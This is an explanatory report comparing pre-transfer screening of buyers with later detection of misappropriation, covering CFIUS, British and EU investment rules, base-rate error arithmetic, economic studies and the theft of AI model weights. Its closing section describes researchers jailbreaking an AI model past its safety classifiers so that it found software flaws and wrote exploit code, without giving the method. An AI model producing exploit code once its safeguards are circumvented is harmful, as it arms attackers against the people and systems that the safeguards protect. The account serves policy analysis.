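# Screening buyers in advance or detecting misappropriation afterwards: how sensitive technology and AI model weights are protected

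## What do screening and later detection each try to prevent?

Governments restrict who may have certain technologies because some owners could use them to cause harm. These technologies include enriched uranium, missile sensors and, more recently, advanced computer chips and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications, so a complete ban on trade would hurt many legitimate users. Governments therefore allow most sales and try to stop the few to buyers who would misuse the technology.

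Screening means checking a buyer, investor or customer before a transfer goes ahead. Later detection means finding out afterwards that someone transferred, used or copied technology without permission. Screeners have to predict what a buyer will do, which is harder than establishing whether a forbidden transfer has happened. But by the time investigators establish that, the technology may be gone.

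### How technology leaves its owner

The most complete way to get a company's technology is to buy the company. The acquirer then decides what happens to the patents, machines and files. Lawyers call this a change of control. An acquirer can also buy only a right to use the technology, or buy a stake and leave the existing managers in charge. Even a small stake may come with a board seat or a right to see technical information, so an investor can learn a lot without controlling the company. In the United States, a government committee known as CFIUS reviews foreign purchases for security risk.

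Some deals involve only technology. The University of Manchester signed an agreement to license two vision-sensing designs, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the licence would have let the company develop, manufacture and sell products based on them. The British government blocked it in July 2022, saying the technology was dual-use and could help build defence capabilities. The parties had no duty to report the deal because, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out, the mandatory rules applied to purchases of companies and this was a purchase of an asset. Officials reviewed the licence because somebody had notified them voluntarily. Six months later, according to the department's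 *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), the government kept the block but clarified what the university had to do about its employees and allowed some sharing of the technology with ministerial agreement.

A lawful customer can also divert the goods, which means sending a lawfully sold item to a user or use that the authorities did not permit. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, gave an example in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Press and other public reports had identified Chinese companies that bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply. A reviewer who looks only at the name on such an order may find nothing wrong.

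Screening buyers does not prevent theft by people who are not buyers. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential material about its AI supercomputers. Over almost a year starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to a personal cloud account. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Beijing technology companies, one of which he ran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). He had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he was benefiting the Chinese government, and in September he sentenced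 Ding on the theft counts to one day less than twelve months. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, received a 46-month sentence for transferring more than 3,600 files from a company that worked on missile detection, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California.

| Route | What reviewers can see beforehand | What only later detection can find |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | The buyer and the terms, if someone reports the deal | Unreported deals, hidden owners, broken conditions |
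| Sale of a stake | The investor and its rights, if the rules cover the stake | Access beyond what the terms allow |
| Sale or licence of the technology | The recipient and the stated use, if the rules cover the deal | Use outside the licence |
| Diversion by a lawful customer | The first customer only | The onward transfer |
| Theft | Nothing, since a thief never applies for approval | The whole event |

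The usual screening tool for goods and technology that cross a border is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. The exporter applies first, and officials approve, refuse or attach conditions after looking at the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The 2025 framework would have required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models to any country. Reviewers would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. The government never enforced this requirement and later removed it.

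### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

Screening and later detection can both produce false positives, where the authorities block, delay, burden or accuse a harmless buyer or transfer, and false negatives, where they let a harmful one through or never notice it. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of all buyers or transfers that are harmful.

Breast cancer screening is a familiar case with good data. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a Dutch study, followed 40,829 screening records from 2019 and found 315 cancers among them over the next five years, a base rate of roughly 0.8%. Radiologists had recalled 2.33% of the women, or about 950, and follow-up tests found cancer in about 260 of them. The other 690 or so were false positives. About 54 cancers were found only later, though a few of those may have been too small to see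 at the time of screening, or not there yet. The radiologists were skilled, and false positives outnumbered the cancers they found mainly because there were almost 130 healthy results for every cancer. In New South Wales, radiologists recalled about 60 women in every thousand, and about 53 of those recalls were false positives, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*.

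The Dutch researchers could count the misses only because they checked again years later. Similarly, when reviewers approve a technology buyer they should have refused, they learn of the mistake only if somebody later detects the misuse. The false negative rate of a screening system is therefore hard to know without decent later detection.

Harmful cases can be much rarer in security work than in medicine. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. If examiners set the lie detector to be sensitive, it flags 8 of the spies along with 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to be strict, it flags only 39 loyal employees and classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but it misses 8 of the 10 spies.

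The general formula is short. Let *p* be the base rate, *s* the share of harmful cases that the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged cases that are really harmful = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the Council's sensitive setting, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, which gives about 0.005, or one spy among every 200 flagged employees. With the same test and a base rate of one in ten, about 36% of flagged employees would be spies. This is one reason to aim a check at a group in which harmful cases are more common, if that group can be identified in advance.

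The polygraph figures do not apply directly to company purchases. The National Research Council's example is hypothetical, and it assumed a better lie detector than the research supported. Reviewers of a purchase can draw on ownership records, contracts and intelligence, so they may well be more accurate than a polygraph. They can also investigate further before deciding, as the Council thought agencies should do after a failed polygraph if they used the test at all. Even a weak test may deter some people, and the Council thought the polygraph probably had some value as a deterrent apart from its accuracy. Counts of refusals do not include harmful buyers who were deterred from applying.

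A broad rule that doesn't test individuals can also produce false positives. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, so it had to cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

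### What model weights are, and why copying matters

That order concerned people using a model over the internet, which is different from handing over the model itself. An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a model's weights are the billions of numbers that set how much each operation counts. Developers first design the arrangement of the operations, called the architecture, and write it in code. At that point the output is close to gibberish. They then train the model by feeding in enormous amounts of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the output is good. With modest supporting code, the finished weights are enough to run the model.

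The product of expensive training is stored in one file or set of files. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old now, but the argument still applies. Reproducing the weights requires computing power, data and training methods, whereas a thief needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Concern in Washington has grown accordingly. In June 2026, Insurance Journal reported fears that adversaries would steal the weights and a senator's request that officials consider how to protect them.

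None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Companies with closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send in requests. The weights are only part of a developer's value. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a developer can gather its weights in one place and guard them, while its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who gets the weights but not the know-how has today's model and some clues about how to build the next one. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a practice known as distillation, without access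 to the weights.

When someone copies a file of model weights, the original stays where it was and the developer's service runs as before. The thief can then make more copies for the price of storage. By contrast, if a customer ships a machine tool to a forbidden factory, the tool is gone from its original site. Missing uranium can also be detected, because an inspector can weigh what remains.

The weights of a leading model can run to terabytes, and one terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore exaggerated slightly when it wrote that people who take weights can send them anywhere in the world instantly. RAND regarded the size as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. But size helps only while the weights are being transferred out. Afterwards, a court can order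 the thief to delete them and an expert can watch the deletion, but neither can show that no other copy exists. Statistical comparisons called provenance tests may reveal that a model in use derives from a stolen one, but they cannot find an unused copy on a disk. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked and could not be retrieved.

A government must therefore decide how much effort to put into screening and how much into later investigation. Screening happens while the owner can still refuse the transfer, which matters most when nobody can get the technology back. But it depends on prediction, burdens every buyer it covers, most of whom may be harmless, and does nothing to stop theft. Investigation can leave most honest buyers alone and work from evidence of what someone actually did, but that evidence may turn up years late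 or never. Stricter screening reduces the reliance on discoveries that may come too late to undo the harm, but it produces more false positives. The right balance depends on the base rate of harmful buyers, how well reviewers can tell buyers apart, and whether the loss is reversible, so it could easily differ between machine tools and model weights.

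## How is a buyer vetted before a deal closes?

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whose other members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. The committee can clear a foreign purchase, attach conditions to it or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it.

Suppose Larkspur, an American company, makes infrared cameras that are on an export control list. Tessel, a private company headquartered abroad, agrees to buy all of Larkspur. Larkspur could export its cameras to Tessel's home country without a licence. But a citizen of another country owns 25% of Tessel's voting shares, and Larkspur would need a licence to export the cameras to that country.

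### Whether the parties have to file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets out exceptions. The parties must file if a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer and the buyer is acquiring a substantial interest in a business that deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They must also file if the American business makes or develops a critical technology and would need government permission to export it to the buyer or one of the buyer's large shareholders. The legal definition of critical technology relies mainly on export control lists and, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, covers weapons, nuclear equipment, certain pathogens and toxins, and many dual-use goods.

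Tessel therefore has to file because of its shareholder, although its own address would raise no problem. It must file at least 30 days before the deal closes. The requirement depends on whether the cameras were a critical technology when the parties signed a binding agreement. If the government had added them to the list a week later, filing would have been voluntary, though CFIUS might still have had the power to review the deal.

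CFIUS can also review much smaller investments. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer of critical technology and gets the right to send an observer to board meetings, which is enough for the committee to review the investment. In another example, a foreigner invests in a fund that buys a stake in a technology company. The fund is exempt from mandatory filing, but the foreigner is not, because the deal gives that person access to the company's unpublished technical information. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of these rules.

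Buyers often file even when they don't have to, because clearance brings a "safe harbour", legal protection against a later review of the same deal. Without clearance, the deal remains open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). After three years, only the committee's chair can start a review, in consultation with the other members.

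### What the buyer has to reveal

Tessel can file either a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form, which CFIUS says is generally no more than five pages, and it has no fee. A notice is much longer and may require a fee. In its filing guidance, CFIUS suggests declarations for deals less likely to raise security concerns. Tessel's shareholder makes its case a poor fit for a declaration, so Tessel files a notice.

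The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Procedures for notices* requires Tessel to name in the notice its immediate parent, its ultimate parent and every company in between, with their addresses and places of incorporation. Tessel must also name the people or organisations that ultimately own the ultimate parent if it is a private company, or every shareholder with more than 5% if it is public. Finally, Tessel must provide personal details of its directors, its officers and any individual who owns 5% or more.

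Shares are only one way to influence a company, so the form also covers others. Tessel must disclose whether a foreign government can appoint its directors or senior officers, and whether one holds rights that might turn into ownership later, for example through a loan. It must also hand over side agreements, name the banks financing the purchase, and state its plans for Larkspur, including any plan to close research facilities or move them abroad. CFIUS often asks for more than the regulation requires, such as details of the passive investors in a fund, or which side first contacted the other about the deal.

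A buyer cannot satisfy these rules by setting up a new company to make the purchase, because CFIUS does not treat a shell company as the real party to a deal. But much of the information still comes from the buyer. If the 25% shareholder secretly holds the shares for somebody else, Tessel might not know, or might lie. CFIUS has other sources, including a threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence. The buyer can also lose its safe harbour, but only if somebody discovers that it gave false information or left something out.

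### From filing to decision

Parties usually send a draft notice first. In 2025, CFIUS staff took an average of about five business days to comment on drafts and between three and four to accept a formal notice. The legal time limits start on the business day after acceptance.

| Stage | Time limit | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a review started by CFIUS itself, or no conclusion |
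| Review of a notice | 45 days | Clearance, with or without conditions, or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the President |
| President's decision | 15 days | Suspension, prohibition or a decision not to intervene |

The time limits for a notice total 120 days if CFIUS uses all of them. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* advises parties to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, including preparation. If CFIUS agrees, the parties can withdraw a notice and refile it to get more time. A US government shutdown pauses the time limits, and lapses in funding in 2025 and 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total.

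CFIUS may respond to a declaration by telling the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form and that they are free to file a notice. They can then close the deal without approval, even if filing the declaration was mandatory, but the law firm Steptoe points out that they have no safe harbour.

After the 45-day review, the committee investigates Tessel's purchase if it has found an unresolved threat. It also investigates deals that would give a foreign government control of an American business, or a foreign buyer control of critical infrastructure, unless it decides that they will not harm national security. At the end of the investigation, the committee may offer Tessel a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions. If no conditions would work, or Tessel refuses them, Tessel can abandon the purchase or the committee can refer it to the President, who must publicly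 announce a decision within 15 days.

If the committee clears the purchase, the CFIUS safe harbour protects Tessel from another review, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. This gives honest buyers certainty. CFIUS can reopen the case if Tessel gave it false or misleading material information or left something important out, or if Tessel seriously breaks a condition and no other remedy is adequate. If Tessel filed honestly, the committee imposed no conditions, and the shareholder obtained Larkspur's designs two years later, CFIUS could not review the purchase again. The government would have to rely on other laws, such as export controls.

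### How the committee judges risk

CFIUS has to base any conditions or referral on an analysis with three parts, which CFIUS defines as follows:

- The threat depends on whether the foreign buyer has the intent and the capability to harm national security.
- The vulnerabilities are the features of the American business that leave national security open to harm.
- The consequences are what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited those vulnerabilities.

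The threat analysis would cover both Tessel and the people behind it. The committee considers whether a government controls the buyer, whether the buyer has done business in sanctioned countries, and whether it has close ties to others who might cause harm. It also looks for patterns, such as several purchases in one sector. In a Federal Register (2026) notice about a faster process for frequent investors, the Treasury described checking a buyer's independence from foreign adversaries as a core part of the analysis. Even if Tessel's own record is excellent, it may have trouble with this check if its shareholder supplies a foreign army.

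Larkspur's vulnerability is that it has designs and know-how with military uses. If it only assembled cameras from parts anyone can buy, the same shareholder would matter much less. The consequence might be that a foreign army gets better night vision, which would be less serious if the army could buy similar cameras elsewhere.

In July 2026 CFIUS staff published a matrix that applies these three ideas to eight kinds of risk, including technology transfer, cybersecurity and the supply of goods to the government. For technology transfer, a buyer can count as a threat if it shows the intent and capability to pass sensitive technology on without permission, or to take actions that could have that result. The stated aim of conditions is to prevent both deliberate and accidental transfers, so a careless buyer can be a problem as well as a hostile one. The matrix has no scores or cut-off, and CFIUS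 staff describe it as illustrative, so an outsider cannot use it to tell whether a particular deal would pass.

The committee needs credible evidence of the risk and must find that other laws are not adequate to deal with it, but it does not have to show that harm is likely. The President can prohibit a deal on credible evidence that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security. This low standard makes sense if the possible harm is severe, but it will block some buyers who would never have done anything wrong.

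Conditions let the committee approve a deal without fully trusting the buyer. For Larkspur, the committee might bar the shareholder from seeing technical information, keep production in the United States, and require a government-approved security officer. Such terms must allow officials to verify compliance, so a conditional approval adds to the later work of detecting violations.

### What happened to the 2025 filings

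CFIUS completed its work on 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025. Some deals appear more than once among these 347 filings, which are often described as 347 transactions. The National Law Review subtracted the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice and the 37 notices that parties withdrew and refiled within the year, leaving about 274 separate deals.

CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 short-form declarations, or 66%, down from 78% in 2024. It asked for a full notice in 36 cases and could not reach a conclusion in 11, and the parties withdrew one. The National Law Review suggests that the rate may have fallen because buyers filed declarations for harder cases or because the committee became stricter, and the published figures fit either explanation.

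CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices (55%). Parties withdrew 61 notices, 58 of them after an investigation had begun, usually because CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk and they wanted more time to consider the conditions it proposed. They refiled 51 of these and abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the parties would not accept the ones it proposed. Those seven deals failed over security without a presidential order, so counting only prohibitions understates how often the process stops a purchase.

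In 2025, CFIUS adopted conditions in connection with 25 notices, about 12% of the total. Law firms drew opposite conclusions from its annual report. Steptoe compared the 12% with the previous year's 9% and reported an increase. The National Law Review counted only the 15 notices cleared with a mitigation agreement, or 7%, and reported a fall from 9.6%. Most of the other conditions applied to deals that the parties were abandoning or to the period while a review was under way. The 9.6% excluded refilings, however, while the 7% included them. Without the 37 notices refiled in the same year, the 7% becomes nearly 9%, so the rate at which CFIUS cleared deals on conditions may have changed little. Both agree that CFIUS used conditions much more in 2022 and 2023, when the figure was above 20%.

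The President prohibited two of the purchases that parties notified in 2025. They appear to be Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems and HieFo's purchase of the semiconductor company EMCORE, which the Congressional Research Service lists among only 11 prohibitions since 1990. In both cases, the President used the strongest power in the American screening system to make a buyer sell a business it already owned. Jupiter makes video technology that US government agencies use, according to the law firm alert *President Trump Issues CFIUS Divestment Order of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems* (2025). *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, gave the Chinese buyer 120 days to sell the company, which it had owned since February 2020.

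Only eight of the 166 filings CFIUS reviewed about companies with critical technologies had an acquirer from China (including Hong Kong), compared with 20 from Japan, 16 from France and 15 from Israel. There may have been fewer than eight separate Chinese deals, since this count includes refilings. Across all sectors, Chinese buyers accounted for 33 notices, more than buyers from any other country, but China was not among the top three countries when CFIUS counted each deal once. This suggests Chinese buyers often had to withdraw and refile.

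Eight filings out of 166 does not measure the share of buyers who are harmful, because most Chinese buyers may be harmless, some buyers from other countries may be harmful, and some buyers may have hidden who owns them. The annual report is a good record of what the committee did, but it doesn't show how often the committee was right, because it doesn't include how many cleared deals later led to a loss of technology or how many of the seven abandoned deals would have been safe.

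### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom relies much more on mandatory filing. Its National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022 with a list of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. As first written, the AI category covered companies that develop or produce AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company in one of these sectors pass 25%, 50% or 75%, or before it gains enough votes to pass or block company resolutions. The rules apply to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. Parties can also notify other deals voluntarily, as happened with the University of Manchester's licence.

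Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. The assessment takes up to 30 more working days, and the government can add another 45. Ministers then either clear the deal or issue a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it.

The British government reported receiving 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025, calling in 56 deals and issuing 17 final orders. It received more than three times as many filings as CFIUS handled in 2025, although Britain's economy is much smaller. CFIUS investigated 55% of its notices, while Britain called in about one deal for every 20 notifications. Most American filers choose to file, and they have more reason to if they expect trouble, whereas the British rules bring in many routine deals. The lower British rate therefore doesn't show that officials there are more lenient. The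 British system depends less on the parties' judgement of risk, but its officials have to look through many more harmless cases.

The two countries also differ in how they treat deals that close without approval. In Britain, a purchase that needed approval but closed without it is legally void. The buyer can apply for approval afterwards, but may face a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. For deals outside the mandatory sectors, ministers can intervene for up to five years after completion, but must act within six months of learning of the deal. In the United States, an unapproved purchase is valid unless the government acts against it. A buyer who ignores a duty to file risks a civil penalty, and CFIUS formally found two such violations in 2025. A buyer with no duty to file breaks no rule by closing,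 but may have to sell the business years later, as Suirui did.

The European Union has no equivalent of CFIUS. Each member state decides which investments to allow. The regulation that has applied since 2020 mainly requires governments to share information, and it does not require them to have a screening system. The European Commission can give an opinion on a deal but cannot block it.

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a replacement that would require every member state to screen foreign investments in a common set of sensitive areas. These include AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, and military and dual-use goods. The new rules also cover purchases by EU companies that a foreign investor controls, so investors can't use such companies to avoid national screening. National governments will keep the final decision. The new rules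 apply only 18 months after the regulation enters into force, so the older rules still govern deals in December 2026. For now, the law of the country where the target company is located determines which deals require a filing and whether a deal that closes without approval is void.

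## What does screening cost buyers who pose no risk?

Suppose Tessel, the foreign company that wants to buy the camera maker Larkspur, is harmless, and its 25% shareholder has no plan to pass camera designs to anyone. CFIUS cannot know this, so its review could still hurt Tessel in several ways. A presidential prohibition is the least likely of them.

Tessel might withdraw because officials signal that no conditions would satisfy them. It might get approval with conditions, and then pay for years for a security officer and compliance checks that guard against a threat that doesn't exist. Or it might have to wait several months for the review, during which a bank's loan offer could expire or a rival bidder who needs no approval could close first.

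Some of the cost falls on the seller. If Larkspur's owners expect screening to delay or block Tessel's bid, they may accept a lower offer from an American company, which has less reason to bid high if it doesn't have to outbid Tessel. *From screening to structuring* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that investment controls now affect the price and timing of sensitive deals, and which side bears the risk that approval never comes. Tessel's lawyers may also see the shareholder as a problem and advise the company to buy a camera maker in another country, a decision that no government statistic records.

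### How many flags would be wrong?

CFIUS dealt with 347 filings in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that each was a separate deal and that 2% were harmful, which makes about 7 harmful deals and 340 harmless ones. If screening flagged 80% of the harmful deals and 10% of the harmless ones, it would miss one or two harmful deals. It would flag about 6 harmful deals and 34 harmless ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

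Nobody knows the true base rate, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on it.

| Share of deals that are harmful (assumed) | Harmful deals flagged | Harmless deals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4 | 34.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 5.6 | 34.0 | 14% |
| 10% | 27.8 | 31.2 | 47% |

The number of harmless deals flagged hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the deals are harmless in each case. To reduce it, reviewers have to get better at recognising harmless buyers. In the 2% case, even if the screen caught every harmful deal, only 17% of the deals it flagged would be harmful. Halving its errors on harmless deals instead would bring that share to about 25%.

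How much the 34 wrong flags matter depends on what a flag leads to. Another 45 days of questions would be a nuisance, but if a flag ends the deal, 34 companies have lost a buyer who posed no risk. CFIUS investigates far more deals than it stops, so most of its flags lead only to more questions. The example therefore doesn't estimate how many harmless deals CFIUS stops.

### Why nobody knows the real error rates

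When a purchase is blocked, nobody finds out what the buyer would have done with the technology. In medical screening, by contrast, a follow-up test usually shows when a radiologist has recalled a healthy woman. After a wrong approval, investigators can at least watch the company. The obvious way to study wrong refusals would be to approve a random sample of suspicious purchases and see what happens, but no government is likely to do that.

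Secrecy makes the problem worse. US law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, so outsiders usually can't examine the evidence behind a failed deal, or even learn that there was a filing. Only a few countries publish the number of deals they prohibit (Eichenauer and Wang 2024, *Mild Deglobalization*).

A deal can be hard to classify even with hindsight. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, describe Kateeva, an American start-up founded in 2008 by scientists trained at MIT. It made a printer for manufacturing OLED displays, the kind used in expensive televisions and phones. American venture capital firms paid for the early work but became less willing to fund a business that needed so much equipment. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors, including two large display makers. Its plans to list its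 shares in the United States stalled, a loan agreement in 2019 gave the Chinese investors more control, and the founders and senior engineers began to leave. Manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

The investment in Kateeva looks like a false negative. In 2016, CFIUS could review only investments that gave a foreigner control. But Paine and colleagues think Kateeva probably needed the money. If the government had blocked the investment, Kateeva might have gone bankrupt, and critics could have cited it as a promising company that screening had put out of business. The investment may have both kept the company in business and moved its technology abroad.

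### What economists have measured

Since researchers can't observe the errors directly, they look at what happens to deals, share prices and inventions when governments tighten the rules. Eichenauer and Wang gathered data on cross-border purchases of companies, or stakes in them, in 43 countries from 2007 to 2022. All the countries were members of the European Union or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Because they introduced screening at different times and in different sectors, the researchers could compare a newly screened sector with the same sector in other countries and with other sectors in the same country. This removes the effects of events such as a national recession or a worldwide boom in chips.

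The researchers estimate that screening reduced the number of deals in a sector by between 11.7% and 16%, or 20 to 27 deals per country. The drop was immediate and faded after two years. The number of deals did not later rise above its old level, so some of the lost deals were probably cancelled rather than postponed. Purchases of less than half a company fell, while purchases of half or more rose. The researchers attribute this to legal costs, which weigh more heavily on small deals. That seems plausible, since a filing for a 10% stake may cost nearly as much as a filing for the whole company.

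The 11.7% to 16% drop includes deals that governments prohibited and harmful buyers who stayed away, which is what screening is for, so it isn't a false positive rate. Eichenauer and Wang think the drop is too large for these deals and buyers alone to explain, and that uncertainty and legal costs put off many harmless buyers, but they say they cannot separate the two effects with their data. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Navigating in the dark*, 86% of screening decisions in the European Union in 2024 were clearances without conditions, so most buyers who go through the process are acceptable to the officials who examine them. The buyers who stay away could pose more risk, though, because a buyer with something to hide has more reason to avoid a review.

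Eichenauer and Wang mention an earlier study of 17 OECD countries between 2012 and 2018, which found no decrease in foreign investment from screening. That study measured the money invested, while theirs counts deals. The two findings may be compatible, because if screening mainly discourages small stakes, the number of deals could fall substantially while the total invested barely changes.

Share prices give some idea of what sellers lose. The finance researchers Godsell, Lel and Miller studied companies affected by a 2007 law that gave CFIUS wider powers. In an early version of their work, they found that these companies lost between 1.12% and 2.15% of their value on average, according to Cox Today, a publication of Southern Methodist University's business school. That came to between $24.9 billion and $47.9 billion over a three-day window. Prices probably fell because fewer possible bidders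 meant shareholders were less likely to be bought out at a premium. A three-day price movement shows what investors feared, which may differ from what the law eventually cost them.

*National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* found similar reactions to individual refusals. After CFIUS stopped a purchase, the share prices of other companies in the target's industry fell. Foreign takeovers in the industry also fell, and domestic buyers did not make up the difference. Chinese companies made 92% of the bids CFIUS refused, so if takeovers by buyers from other countries also fell, refusals aimed almost entirely at Chinese buyers discouraged others too.

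Start-ups may be especially sensitive to screening, because many of their founders and investors hope to make their money by selling to a larger company. He, Huang and Jia (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling?*, collected news reports of foreign purchases that CFIUS blocked between 2008 and 2017, and compared American start-ups in the affected sectors with start-ups elsewhere, before and after the first such report. Start-ups in an affected sector then patented about 18% fewer inventions, and the effect lasted around three years. In the technologies they knew best, the drop was about 26%, and later inventors cited those patents less. They patented more in less familiar fields, but the quality of that work did not immediately improve.

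These start-ups had done nothing to attract CFIUS's attention, and most had probably never received a foreign bid. If the estimate is right, one refusal harms a whole sector, including the country's own inventors. I would treat the 18% with some caution, because it comes from a working paper and CFIUS doesn't pick sectors at random.

 It tends to act where foreign interest is already a political issue, and patenting in such a sector might have slowed for other reasons.

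Export controls produce a similar side effect among customers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on its restricted lists. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the lists, used supply-chain records to find the American firms that sold to them, and compared those suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry.

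The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, and less likely to take on new ones. The researchers attribute this to suppliers avoiding buyers they could not be sure of, because an American exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed company. Some of the dropped customers may well have been planning to pass goods on. The rest were false positives, dropped by private companies without any official decision.

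The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries within three years. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% after the announcements, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. The $130 billion overstates the cost of false positives, because part of it comes from refusing dangerous customers. The listed Chinese firms found new suppliers in China and bought more from foreign companies that the American rules did not cover, so some of the sales that American firms gave up went to competitors.

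This evidence covers only the costs of screening. *Welche Konsequenzen haben außenwirtschaftliche Investitionskontrollen?* (von Zedlitz, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that even the possibility of screening can deter sound investments and that the security benefits remain unknown. A country could lose 16% of its deals in a sector and still be better off if one of them would have given away something irreplaceable.

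### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Officials can review each company purchase because there are hundreds or thousands a year. The US government could not review each user of the two AI models it restricted in June 2026, one of which Anthropic had released to the general public.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everyone else and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack.

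Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts differ on what happened after the government heard about it. An official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the President, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

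At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

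The export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* To comply with the order, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user and the immigration status of many. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

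In terms of the earlier example, the suspension flagged 100% of harmful users and 100% of harmless ones. The share of flagged users who were harmful was therefore the same as the base rate. If one user in 100,000 was planning an attack, the other 99,999 lost access because of that one.

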